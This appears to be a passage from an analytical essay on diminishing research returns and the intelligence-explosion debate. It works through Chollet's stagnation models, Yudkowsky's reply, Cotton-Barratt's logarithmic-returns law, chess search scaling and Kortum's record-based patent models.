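If *n* grows linearly, then *A* = e^*n* grows exponentially, so Chollet's linear progress and Kurzweil's exponential progress can both describe the same history. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort on computer chips rose 18-fold. The transistor count doubled about 21 times over the same period, so each doubling took about 15 per cent more effort than the last. If we count each doubling as one discovery, *a·q* was about 0.87.

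Computer chess raises the same issue. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy charted chess programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength. The ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and algorithm performance grew exponentially. The center calls Elo the natural measure of skill and treats the chart as evidence against an intelligence explosion.

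But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which each 400 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating grows linearly while its odds grow exponentially. The chart shows that exponentially growing inputs produced equal steps in Elo, but not whether those steps were equally valuable.

Chollet means to measure the value of research, such as how much better we understand physics, rather than the number of papers physicists publish. A forum reply to his later work, *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that people perceive improvement on a logarithmic scale, so exponential gains in computing feel like linear gains in usefulness. If so, the progress that seems steady to him could be exponential.

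### Chollet's self-improving AI

Chollet also applies his argument to an AI system that researches AI and rewrites its own code with what it finds. The first discovery takes time Δ*T* and has impact *K*. Each later discovery has less impact than the one before, by a constant factor *f*ᵢ. Each discovery also speeds up the search for the next, by an amount that depends on a second factor, *f*ₜ.

His text and his formula disagree about this speed-up. In the text, the waits between discoveries form an "exponentially decreasing series", so each wait is the previous one divided by *f*ₜ. In the formula, the wait for the next discovery is

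**ΔT / (fₜ · C)**

where *C* is the accumulated impact of all discoveries so far. Because each addition to *C* is smaller than the last by a constant factor, *C* approaches a ceiling. The AI system's research speed approaches a ceiling too, while the impact of each discovery keeps shrinking. Progress therefore slows exponentially towards zero, and Chollet concludes that the system would stagnate.

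The table compares the two versions when the first discovery takes a year and has an impact of 1. Each later discovery has half the impact of the one before, and *f*ₜ is 3.

| Discovery | Impact | Wait in years (formula) | Impact per year (formula) | Wait in years (text) | Impact per year (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
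| 4 | 0.125 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.037 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.012 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.17 | 0.012 | 0.00005 | 38 |

The formula leads to stagnation whatever the numbers, and with these numbers progress starts to slow after the second discovery. With the waits described in the text, progress keeps accelerating because the threefold speed-up (*f*ₜ = 3) outweighs the halving of impact. It would slow if *f*ₜ were below 2.

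One advantage of the formula is that small discoveries give small speed-ups. In the other version, the tenth discovery has about a five-hundredth of the impact of the first but still triples the system's speed. However, the formula produces stagnation only because it assumes that the impact of discoveries shrinks, and that assumption needs a closer look.

### Rising effort and falling impact

Each discovery might take more effort than the last, or have less impact for the same effort. Chollet calls these two cases "strictly equivalent". They are equivalent for a single step, because halving the impact and doubling the effort both double the effort per unit of impact, but not over many steps.

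Suppose researchers have 1,023 units of effort. If every discovery has an impact of 1 but takes twice the effort of the last, they can make ten discoveries (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023), for a total impact of 10. Doubling their effort would add roughly one more discovery. If instead every discovery takes one unit of effort but has half the impact of the last, starting from 1, they can make 1,023 discoveries with a total impact just under 2, and no amount of extra effort would take the total past 2.

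To offset rising effort, the impact of each unit of effort would have to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the total effort already spent. The thousandth unit would then achieve about a tenth as much as the hundredth, a much slower decline than if impact halved with each unit.

Chollet's two main conclusions depend on different sides of this supposed equivalence. Science can progress linearly for ever only if effort rises and impact does not fall, because a total that grows linearly eventually passes any ceiling. His self-improving AI stagnates completely because impact does fall. He adds that the AI could progress linearly if its resources grew by a factor matching the decline in impact, but if total impact has a ceiling, even that progress must end.

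Suppose instead that each discovery takes twice as much effort as the last but has the same impact. If every discovery triples the AI system's speed, each wait is two-thirds as long as the one before, and the model predicts infinitely many discoveries within three years. If speed is proportional to accumulated impact, as in Chollet's formula, the tenth discovery takes about 19 years and later ones take longer still. Progress slows down but never approaches a ceiling. This supports a weaker version of Chollet's conclusion, that an AI system with fixed resources would keep slowing down, provided that its discoveries add to its speed rather than multiply it.

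Chollet argues for the ceiling by saying there is only so much to discover about intelligence. That may be true, but we can't infer from it how far today's systems are from the limit. He accepts that progress could look exponential at first if enough big discoveries remain. He also considers whether new fields would replenish the supply of discoveries, but argues that each new field would also have less impact than the last.

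### Chollet's later case and Yudkowsky's reply

Chollet returned to the subject in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argues that science is possibly the closest existing thing to a self-improving AI, and that it advances linearly. Whenever one part of such a system improves, he says, another becomes the bottleneck. He even claims that no complex real-world system grows exponentially. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the essay almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

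In the podcast interview, Chollet called this "exponential friction". He compared science to a device whose engine pushes harder the faster it accelerates, until air resistance limits its speed. His examples of friction in science were the time researchers spend communicating, the growing amount they must learn first and the rising price of equipment. These would slow research even if discoveries were as plentiful as ever, so they are separate from thinning. Chollet described the argument as his intuition, not a mathematical proof.

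Yudkowsky answers the claim about constant factors by pointing out that world economic output has grown exponentially. He argues that people keep finding ways around bottlenecks, or the economy would have stalled for lack of wheat in 1200. This refutes the claim as Chollet worded it, but each discovery could still make the next one harder, because an economy can grow exponentially despite that if research effort grows fast enough.

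Yudkowsky says he broadly agrees with Chollet about the recent pace of science, but he disagrees about the cause. He blames human institutions and the need for every new person to learn everything from scratch, when a program could be copied. He also argues that adding people to a problem can achieve very little, citing a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who had coordinated their moves online.

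If Yudkowsky is right about the cause, the growing number of scientists exaggerates how much the search has grown, and discoveries have become scarce to a lesser degree than the record suggests. An AI system without these human limits would then find more left to discover than Chollet expects. Data on the number of researchers and their output can't settle this, because wasted effort and scarcer discoveries both reduce progress per researcher.

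Yudkowsky also asks what would happen if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but could do no new physics or biology experiments. He guesses that progress might be 50 times faster, because computing would hold them back. In the field where *q* is ½ and effort doubles every decade, searching 50 times faster from then on would bring 5.7 discoveries in the first decade instead of one, then 1.6 in the second and 1.2 in the third. In that field, Yudkowsky would be right about the first few years and Chollet about the long run.

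How much the burst achieves depends on how quickly discoveries become harder to make. In computer chips, where this happens much more slowly, the same increase would produce about 28 doublings in the first decade instead of five, if the laws of physics allowed it. That is more than the industry achieved between 1971 and 2021. Logarithmic returns can still allow enormous progress in a short time.

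Yudkowsky's most striking example is AlphaGo Zero, an AI system that taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything human players had learned. It shows that the effort a problem took humans can be a poor guide to the effort it will take a different kind of searcher. But a Go program can play millions of games against itself and find out immediately who won, while most research ideas can't be tested that quickly.

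Gwern, in *Scientific stagnation*, takes a position between the two. He considers diminishing returns one of the most plausible reasons why a singularity, a runaway acceleration of technology, might not happen. But he points out that if difficulty and resources both grow exponentially, the outcome depends on which grows faster. He adds that human intelligence has hardly changed in 1,500 years, so the history of science has never included researchers who could redesign themselves. Full AI might start on a new curve with its own limits.

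Some researchers still expect linear progress after a decade of rapid advances in AI. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), predicts momentous changes within a few years but expects the trend to look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect. He argues that a runaway loop of self-improvement would have to keep running without losing efficiency. Chollet now predicts artificial general intelligence as early as 2030 and wants to build AI that improves without humans in the loop, according to Summify's *François Chollet*, an automated summary of a 2026 interview. This is consistent with his older view, since linear progress can reach a distant goal.

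More recent evidence tests his prediction of stagnation. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee, quotes a November 2026 study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI, though with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic removed the most useful evidence from the public version of the study, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

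If the finding is right, AI research has not begun to stagnate. But the finding doesn't show that *a·q* has passed 1, because effort was growing too. Sceptics quoted in *Iron Makes Iron* point out that Anthropic's spending on computing was rising even faster than its models' capabilities. Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

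## How the spread of difficulty sets the pace

The thinning equation assumes that each discovery makes the next one harder by the same factor. Researchers who solve the easy problems first will be left with harder ones, but how quickly the difficulty rises depends on how many problems there are at each level. If a field has a few easy problems and many that are slightly harder, it will slow only gradually.

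### Chollet's simulation

Chollet supports exponential thinning with a small simulation in *The Singularity is not coming*. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries. Each has an impact and a required effort, each a random number between 0 and 100 with every value equally likely. Researchers enter the field one after another, each with 100 points of effort to spend. Each researcher picks, from the discoveries still available, the set with the highest total impact that requires no more than 100 points in total.

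Across 100 runs, the first researcher contributed an average of 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. The contribution fell by 61 per cent from the first researcher to the second, and by 21 per cent from the second to the third. Chollet calls this an exponential decrease, but an exponential falls by the same proportion at every step.

A short calculation gives a better description of the curve. Let impact and effort both run from 0 to 1, so that each researcher has one unit of effort. *N* is the number of possible discoveries and *E* is the total effort spent so far. To get the most impact, researchers take the discoveries with the highest ratio of impact to effort first. At any moment they have taken roughly all those with a ratio above some threshold *t*, which falls as they work. While *t* is at least 1, they have taken a discovery of impact *v* if its effort is below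 *v*/*t*. Adding up the effort and the impact of everything taken gives

**E = N · ∫₀¹ v²/(2t²) dv = N/(6t²)**

**cumulative impact = N · ∫₀¹ v²/t dv = N/(3t)**

The first equation gives *t* = √(*N*/(6*E*)), and putting this into the second gives

**cumulative impact = √(2NE/3), for E up to N/6**

With *N* = 100, the formula can be compared with Chollet's results and with a true exponential that starts from his first two figures.

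| Researcher | Chollet's simulation | Square-root formula | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 801 | 816 | 801 |
| 2nd | 310 | 338 | 310 |
| 3rd | 246 | 260 | 120 |
| 10th | | 132 | 0.2 |

The formula's values are slightly too high, probably because it assumes researchers can make fractions of a discovery, while researchers in the simulation often have a few points left over. The exponential is already off by half at the third researcher.

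The same calculation gives the number of discoveries, √(3*NE*/2). The first researcher makes about twelve, the second five and the third four. The average impact of a discovery stays the same, but the effort needed for each one rises in equal steps, from about 13 effort points for the tenth discovery to 27 for the twentieth and 40 for the thirtieth. So in Chollet's own model the thinning factor *q* rises towards 1 instead of staying constant. It is about 0.5 after the first discovery and 0.91 after the tenth.

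This undermines his conclusion that exponentially growing effort produces linear progress. If total effort doubles every decade, its square root grows by 41 per cent every decade, so cumulative impact grows exponentially at half the rate of effort.

That phase ends when total effort reaches *N*/6, or about 17 researchers in a field of 100 discoveries. After that, each researcher's contribution falls linearly, reaching zero when about 50 researchers have found everything. Chollet correctly says that the number of available discoveries only changes the scale of the graph, but that scale determines how many times total effort can double before the exponential phase ends. Starting from one researcher, effort can double about four times with 100 discoveries and 17 times with a million.

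Chollet's uniform distributions were a guess. He chose them because he had no data and thought anything else would be too wild a guess. A uniform distribution puts 90 per cent of the problems between 10 and 100 effort points, 9 per cent between 1 and 10, and 1 per cent below that. Someone else with no data could have put equal numbers of problems in each of those ranges and got a different law.

### The law of logarithmic returns

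Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out that alternative in 2014. His law of logarithmic returns applies to areas with many one-off problems that are not too similar, such as a research field. It makes three assumptions:

- Difficulties spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, so about as many problems cost between 1 and 10 units of effort as between 10 and 100.
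- Harder problems are neither more nor less valuable on average.
- The benefits are not too heavy-tailed, meaning that no single problem is worth vastly more than the next best.

Suppose there are ten problems at each of four levels of difficulty, and a problem takes 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 units of effort to solve, depending on its level. Researchers solve the first ten with 10 units, the next ten with another 100, the third ten with another 1,000 and the last ten with another 10,000. Each tenfold increase in total effort brings roughly ten more solutions and the same additional benefit. If effort grows exponentially, the benefit grows linearly, the pattern that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher inferred in 1978 from counts of first-rate discoveries.

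Cotton-Barratt uses the law to connect two seemingly conflicting histories. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly despite exponentially growing resources, while computer chips have improved exponentially. He suggests that exponentially growing effort may have produced a steady flow of breakthroughs in both fields. Each new drug adds one to the list of medicines, but each breakthrough in manufacturing cuts costs by a percentage, so the gains compound. He acknowledges that the trend in drug approvals may have other explanations, which makes it weak evidence for the law.

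The second assumption matters because even a modest correlation between difficulty and value is enough to turn linear progress into exponential growth or stagnation. Suppose, in the four-level example, that a problem ten times as hard is worth twice as much. The four levels then bring benefits of 10, 20, 40 and 80, so each tenfold increase in effort roughly doubles the total, and exponentially growing effort produces exponential progress. If the harder problem is worth half as much instead, the levels bring 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25, and the total never reaches 20 however many levels follow.

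### Choosing which problems to solve

Researchers can only take the easiest problems first if they know which ones are easy. Cotton-Barratt compares three ways of choosing:

- **Optimal selection** takes the problems with the highest ratio of benefit to cost first, as Chollet's researchers do. It requires knowing both.
- **Difficulty-based selection** takes the easiest problem first, whatever it is worth.
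- **Naive selection** puts equal effort into every unsolved problem at once, which makes sense if nobody knows anything about them.

He expects real fields to fall between optimal and naive selection. Optimal selection also gives roughly logarithmic returns, because if difficulty ranges over several orders of magnitude and benefits vary less, the ratio of benefit to difficulty also ranges widely. Under naive selection, researchers still solve the easiest problems first, but returns diminish more slowly.

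To see how much more slowly, he set up a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems. The first takes 1 unit to solve, and each one after that takes 5 per cent more than the last. The hardest takes 125 units, and all 100 together take about 2,610. (He gives 2,484, which is the total for the first 99.) The table adds difficulty-based selection for comparison.

| Effort spent | Solved, easiest first | Effort for the next | Solved, all at once | Effort for the next |
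|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 49 | 11 | 16 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 50 | 58 | 34 |
| 2,000 | 94 | 98 | 81 | 47 |
| 2,610 | 100 | | 100 | |

After 200 units, researchers who know how hard each problem is have solved three times as many problems as those who don't. Both groups finish at the same point, because the second group's early work on hard problems eventually leads to solutions. Knowing better which problems are easy therefore makes discoveries come earlier but makes the later slowdown steeper.

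Under exactly logarithmic returns, the effort needed for the next solution would double as total effort grows from 1,000 to 2,000 units. It nearly doubles when researchers start with the easiest problems, but under naive selection it rises only 1.4-fold, because the effort is spread over fewer unsolved problems. With 200 problems instead of 100, it rises 1.9-fold. Cotton-Barratt suspects that this departure from logarithmic returns is mostly an artefact of the model, since in most fields the number of open questions grows as people work on them.

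Spreading effort equally across approaches can be good planning. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) models a researcher who has several approaches to a single problem and learns how hard it is by failing. In this model, the best policy is to work equally on the approaches that have had the least effort so far, and to look for a new approach once all of them have had enough effort without success.

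### A general rule

Chollet's square root and Cotton-Barratt's logarithm are cases of one rule. Suppose that all problems are equally valuable, that researchers take the easiest first, and that the number of problems easier than *d* is *C*·*d*^*k*. The exponent *k* says how quickly problems become more plentiful as they get harder. By the time researchers reach difficulty *d*, the number solved and the total effort are

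**n = C · d^k**

**E = ∫₀ᵈ x · C·k·x^(k−1) dx = C · k/(k+1) · d^(k+1)**

The second equation shows that *d* grows as *E*^(1/(*k*+1)). Putting this into the first gives

**n grows as E^(k/(k+1))**

If difficulty is uniformly distributed, twice the range contains twice as many problems, so *k* = 1 and the rule gives a square root. As *k* approaches 0, the number of problems in each order of magnitude of difficulty becomes constant. There are then *C*/*x* problems per unit of difficulty near *x*, so total effort grows in proportion to *d* while the number solved grows as ln *d*, which is the logarithmic law.

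| k | Discoveries grow as | Result of 1,000 times the effort | Effort for ten times the discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | ln E | a fixed number more | rises exponentially with the number |
| 0.5 | E^(1/3) | 10 times as many | 1,000 times |
| 1 | E^(1/2) | 32 times as many | 100 times |
| 2 | E^(2/3) | 100 times as many | 32 times |
| 5 | E^(5/6) | 316 times as many | 16 times |

For any *k* above 0, exponentially growing effort produces exponentially growing discoveries for as long as the spread of difficulty continues. Progress becomes linear only in the limit as *k* approaches 0. Chollet's conclusion therefore requires both that easy problems are solved first and that each tenfold range of difficulty contains no more problems than the easier range before it.

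The same rule can account for better tools. Suppose that effort per year is constant and search speed is proportional to *n*, the number of past discoveries. The effort needed for the next discovery grows as *n*^(1/*k*), so the number of discoveries per year is proportional to *n*^(1−1/*k*), and *n* grows with time *t* as *t*^*k*. The pace of discovery rises if *k* = 2, stays constant if *k* = 1, and falls if *k* = ½.

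A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, derives an equivalent rule for spending money. If the amount that people can spend at each level of value per dollar follows a power law, total value is a power of total spending, except that an inverse-square law makes it logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt replied that he still favoured the logarithmic version for important breakthroughs. He thought a power law might suit research funding better, because there could be a lot of mediocre research to fund.

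In *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical model of AI-driven discovery, the effort needed to make *D* discoveries instead grows as *D*^α, where α equals (*k*+1)/*k*. *NOVA* uses α = 2 for elementary mathematics, 1.5 for competition problems, 1.2 for research mathematics and 1.05 for open problems. With these values, ten times as many discoveries would take 100 times the effort in elementary mathematics but only about 11 times the effort among open problems, because so many open problems are just beyond current reach. These values of α are illustrative guesses, not measurements, and *NOVA* warns that other barriers, such as checking the results, may matter more for open problems.

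### Measuring the spread

One way to measure how difficulty varies is to have language models attempt the same problems many times. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) used data on small language models that made many independent attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of failing all *m* attempts is (1−*p*)^*m*, which falls exponentially as *m* grows. The data confirmed this for individual problems. But across the whole set, the share of unsolved problems fell much more slowly, roughly as a power of *m*.

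A hundred attempts will almost certainly solve a problem with a one-in-ten chance of success per attempt, and almost certainly fail on one with a one-in-ten-thousand chance. As attempts increase, the easy problems get solved and the unsolved share depends more and more on the hard ones. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of problems with success chance *p* behaves like *p*^(*b*−1) for small *p*, the share still unsolved after *m* attempts at each problem eventually falls as *m*^(−*b*). If *b* = ½, cutting the unsolved share to a tenth of its current value takes a hundred times as many attempts.

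They also estimated *b* from the spread of success rates alone, and the estimate closely matched the power law in the data. So returns to search can be predicted from the spread of difficulty, at least when one model keeps trying a fixed set of problems. But people had already solved these problems, and nobody knows whether unsolved research problems have a similar spread.

Historical records are harder to interpret. Arbesman (2009), in *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery*, found that the ease of discovering mammal species, chemical elements and minor planets had declined exponentially. Under the general rule, difficulty grows as *E*^(1/(*k*+1)), so when effort grows exponentially, difficulty also rises exponentially over time, whatever the value of *k*. Arbesman's result is therefore consistent with Chollet's view but doesn't single it out. To tell a logarithmic field from a square-root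 one, we'd need to plot ease against total effort instead of time.

### Where the logarithmic law fails

The law can't hold from the beginning of a field. A pure logarithm has an infinite slope at zero, so the first hour of work would be infinitely productive. In Cotton-Barratt's spreadsheet, the first ten problems take 13 units of effort in total and the last ten take about 1,015. At first each problem takes little more effort than the one before, so progress is almost proportional to effort. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number of contributors. It found a logarithmic relation in mature fields and a square-root relation in young ones. This fits the idea that young fields have better returns, though Cotton-Barratt is unsure how well the number of first-rate contributors measures progress.

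A field can also run out of problems. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* describes this in AI benchmarks, where scores plotted against the logarithm of the computing used rise in a nearly straight line, then flatten as they approach 100 per cent. Even a field whose problems are all equally hard slows down if people search at random, because they keep finding the same things. *A Coupon-Collector Model of Machine-Aided Discovery* (2017) shows that the undiscovered share falls exponentially in this case. With 100 equally likely discoveries, 100 random draws turn up about 63 of them, and the next 100 add about 23 more.

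The law also fails where one discovery is worth far more than all the others. Progress then comes in a jump, at a point that depends on how hard that discovery is. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (2017) makes a similar point about charities, whose returns decline smoothly only if there are no large gaps in value between one opportunity and the next.

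Forecasters can still use a logarithm for a single big problem, but it then describes their expectations rather than the course of progress. If they don't know the difficulty even to the nearest order of magnitude, Cotton-Barratt suggests treating every order of magnitude between a lower limit *x* and an upper limit *y* as equally likely. The chance of success by the time researchers have spent *z* is then

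**log(z/x) / log(y/x)**

If a problem might cost anything from 1 million to 1 billion dollars to solve, each doubling of total spending within that range has a 10 per cent chance of solving it, as judged at the start. If spending reaches 100 million dollars without success, the chance that the next doubling will solve it rises to 30 per cent. That increase comes entirely from the assumption that the problem can't cost more than a billion. Cotton-Barratt also gives cases where the formula doesn't apply, such as a project with a lot of routine work of known cost, because no breakthrough can finish the project for less than that cost.

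### Returns to searching deeper

Within a single problem, more effort can let a search look further ahead. A chess program examines its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on, which forms a tree. If each position allows *b* moves, looking *D* moves ahead takes about *b*^*D* evaluations. With ten moves per position, looking four moves ahead takes 10,000 evaluations, and looking six ahead takes a million.

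In *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, a forum post about how much an AI system gains by thinking longer without collecting new data, Oliver Sourbut asks whether extra reasoning can avoid this. A search that makes *E* evaluations and considers *b* options at each step reaches a depth of log *E*/log *b*, so returns are logarithmic if every extra level of depth brings the same gain. Good judgement about which branches to ignore makes the search deeper, but the returns remain logarithmic. With a billion evaluations, a program that considers 30 moves at each position can look six moves ahead, while one that considers only the best three can look almost 19 ahead, though each further move still triples its work.

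Computer chess fits this well. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) tracked chess programs from 1957 to 2019, while their computing power rose by a factor of 100 million. Each tenfold increase went with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. Algorithms also improved over those years, so they may account for some of the gain. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping one neural network fixed and changing only the amount of search. Over most of the range, each doubling of search added about 81 points, or about 269 per tenfold increase.

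The same returns follow a power law with an exponent of 0.6 when measured in odds of winning instead of Elo points, since ten times the computing brings about four times the odds. Sourbut acknowledges that his examples depend on whether the scale for measuring output is natural.

Returns can also be worse than logarithmic. In *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, a comparison over more than 110,000 games, the Elo gain from each doubling of Stockfish's search shrank almost to zero. The results for the deepest searches come from only a few hundred games, but we should expect some flattening as a program approaches perfect play.

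In oil exploration, deeper searches take more effort and easy finds become scarcer. Thompson and colleagues estimate that ten times the computing raised BP's drilling success rate by 43 percentage points, while the growing scarcity of easy wells lowered it by 14 points a year. On those figures, BP had to more than double its computing every year to keep its success rate steady.

Sourbut considers two possible exceptions. In the first, the gains grow with depth. If each level takes ten times as much effort as the last but doubles the value of the result, value grows as *E*^0.3, a power law, and exponentially growing effort again yields exponential progress. In the second, researchers can search deeply without the number of possibilities exploding. A lock with six ten-digit dials has a million combinations, but if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most 60 tries.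 An experiment that shows whether an intermediate step works narrows the search in a research project in the same way, and no amount of extra thinking is a good substitute for that feedback.

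## Why beating the best known design gets harder

In many fields of technology, a discovery is a design that beats the best one known so far, so every success raises the standard for the next. A farmer wants the variety of sugar cane with the highest yield, and a new variety with a lower yield is no use to him. Mathematics is different, because a mathematician who solves an easy problem adds to the stock of solved problems even if others have already solved harder ones.

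Evenson and Kislev (1976), in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, treat applied research as a series of random draws from a pool of possible designs, and basic research as work that changes the pool. Researchers test each design they draw, adopt it if it beats the current best, and otherwise keep the one they have.

The idea came from the history of sugar cane breeding in Barbados. Breeders there began working with random crosses in 1880. They released ten important varieties between 1902 and 1912 but only one between 1914 and 1928. In 1929 they started a second programme, which crossed chosen parents to strengthen particular traits. It produced 14 important varieties in a decade. The first five took 1,800 seedlings each, and the next nine took 2,700 each. The old programme, still running at the same station, needed 13,000 seedlings per success.

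### The chance of a record

Suppose researchers have tested *K* designs, all independent draws from the same pool. To find the chance that the next one will be the best so far, imagine all *K* + 1 designs lined up in the order of testing. Nothing distinguishes one draw from another in advance, so the best design is equally likely to be in any position. The chance that it is in the last position is

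**1/(K + 1)**

For large *K* this is about 1/*K*. The result depends only on how the designs rank, so it holds for any distribution of quality, including a bell curve or a power law, as long as ties are negligible.

The first design is always a record, the second has a chance of 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. Adding these up gives the expected number of records:

**1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K ≈ ln K + 0.58**

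The 0.58 is Euler's constant, which *A record-driven growth process* (2008) gives more precisely as 0.577215. Researchers can expect 7.5 records from a thousand draws and 14.4 from a million.

A field that tests 100 designs a year would expect about five records in its first year, 2.3 in the next nine years and another 2.3 in the ninety years after that. After *K* designs have been tested, the chance that *m* more bring no record is *K*/(*K* + *m*), because the best of all *K* + *m* must be among the first *K*. To have an even chance of one more improvement, researchers must therefore test as many designs again as the field has tested in its whole history. The average wait is infinite, as *Breaking records in the evolutionary race* points out, because the current best is occasionally so good that almost nothing in the pool can beat it.

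The record rule also gives a reason for the constant thinning factor that the thinning equation assumes. When a new design beats the old best, it is equally likely to have any rank among the designs better than the old one. Each record therefore multiplies the chance of further records by a random fraction between 0 and 1. The average fraction is ½, but the effect of a long series of multiplications depends on the geometric mean, which is 1/e, or about 0.37. So if we count records, *q* is effectively 0.37 for every pool, whereas with a list of separate problems the rate of thinning depended on how difficulty was spread.

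### Why patents stayed flat while research grew

Charles Jones found that research staff had multiplied since the 1950s without speeding up productivity growth. American inventors were also still obtaining about as many patents a year as before. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) uses this rule to explain all three trends, in a model where researchers draw new production techniques at random and technological breakthroughs become harder to find as the best techniques improve.

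In an earlier version, Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, assumed that an inventor can patent an idea only if it beats every earlier idea for the same product. Each new idea then has a chance of about 1/*K*, so for each product

**patents per year = new ideas per year / total ideas so far**

If the number of new ideas per year is constant, the total number of ideas keeps growing and patents become rarer. If the yearly number grows at a steady rate *g*, the total eventually grows at the same rate, and the number of patents per product per year settles at *g*. If research doubles every decade, that means one patent per product every 14 years. An economy with a million products and research growing at 4 per cent a year would produce 40,000 patents a year, roughly the number Americans received in 1915, 1950 and 1985.

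In this model, companies keep paying for research because patents become more valuable. As the population grows, each new technique helps to make more goods, and the value of a patent rises as fast as the cost of finding a technique to patent. If the population stopped growing, research would become unprofitable and productivity would stop growing.

Kortum considered a simpler explanation, that companies were patenting a smaller share of their inventions. Surveys of research managers did not support it, but he thought the question needed more work. US patent counts have also risen steeply since 1985, which Charles Jones takes as evidence for a different model.

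### How much better each record is

How much the technology improves depends on both the number of records and how common very good designs are in the pool.

Let *F̄*(*x*) be the share of designs in the pool that are better than *x*, and let *Z* be the best design after *K* draws. *F̄*(*Z*) is then the chance that the next draw will beat the current best. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proves that *K* times this chance settles into the same distribution for any continuous pool:

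**Pr(K · F̄(Z) ≥ m) → e^(−m) as K grows**

The proof starts from the probability that all *K* draws are no better than *x*, which is (1 − *F̄*(*x*))^*K*. The product *K*·*F̄*(*Z*) is at least *m* when at least *m*/*K* of the pool is better than *Z*, which means that none of the draws came from the top *m*/*K*. This has probability (1 − *m*/*K*)^*K*, which approaches e^(−*m*) as *K* grows.

The chance of beating the best is therefore 1/*K* multiplied by a random factor, which averages 1 and reflects how lucky the search has been. The factor is below 0.1 about one time in ten. A field that made an exceptional find early may then need more than ten times as many draws for its next improvement as you would expect from its history.

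To find the typical quality of the best design, set *F̄*(*Z*) equal to 1/*K* and solve for *Z*:

- In a Pareto tail, *F̄*(*x*) = *x*^(−β), so *Z* = *K*^(1/β).
- In an exponential tail, *F̄*(*x*) = e^(−θ*x*), so *Z* = ln *K*/θ.
- In a bounded pool with qualities spread evenly from 0 to 1, *F̄*(*x*) = 1 − *x*, so *Z* = 1 − 1/*K*.

| Pool | Best after 1,000 draws | Best after 1,000,000 draws | If the number of draws grows exponentially |
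|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, β = 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | exponential progress, as fast as the draws |
| Pareto, β = 3 | 10 | 100 | exponential progress, a third as fast |
| Exponential, θ = 1 | 6.9 | 13.8 | linear progress |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 1 | 3.1 | 4.8 | progress roughly as the square root of time |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | approaches a ceiling of 1 |

All five pools have the same expected number of records, 7.5 and then 14.4, but the size of each improvement differs. On average, each new record improves on the last by the same amount (1/θ) in the exponential pool and by the same percentage in a Pareto pool. In the evenly spread pool, it closes half of the remaining gap to the ceiling on average.

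If the number of draws doubles every decade, the best design from the Pareto pool with β = 3 grows by 2.3 per cent a year indefinitely. The best design from the exponential pool with θ = 1 gains 0.07 a year. This is 1 per cent a year when the best design stands at 6.9, but only half a per cent a century later, when it stands at 13.8.

Kortum proved that only a Pareto tail keeps the percentage steps constant. A design that beats the current best, *x*, must have the same chance of beating it by a factor of *y* whatever *x* is. If *F̄*(*x*) is the chance that a new design beats *x*, this requires *F̄*(*xy*) = *F̄*(*x*)·*F̄*(*y*), which only a power of *x* satisfies. His model therefore needs a Pareto pool to produce both steady patenting and steady percentage growth in productivity.

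With a thinner tail, the search may eventually stop being worth its cost. After a thousand draws from the exponential pool, the next draw has about a one in a thousand chance of improving the yield, and an improvement adds 1 on average. The expected gain is 0.001 a year, which is worth 0.02 today at an interest rate of 5 per cent. A breeder would stop if a trial cost more than that. Evenson and Kislev call such a technology exhausted. The exhaustion is economic, so cheaper trials can end it. Halving the cost of a trial would justify testing another thousand designs, which would bring 0.7 more improvements on average.

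### Testing the Pareto pool against chips

The β of the Pareto tail is the same β as in the idea production function. If *S* is the number of draws per year, differentiating *Z* = *K*^(1/β) gives

**growth rate of Z = (1/β) · S · Z^(−β)**

This is the idea production function with *Z* as the technology level and λ = 1, so in Kortum's model the exponent measures how rare very good designs are.

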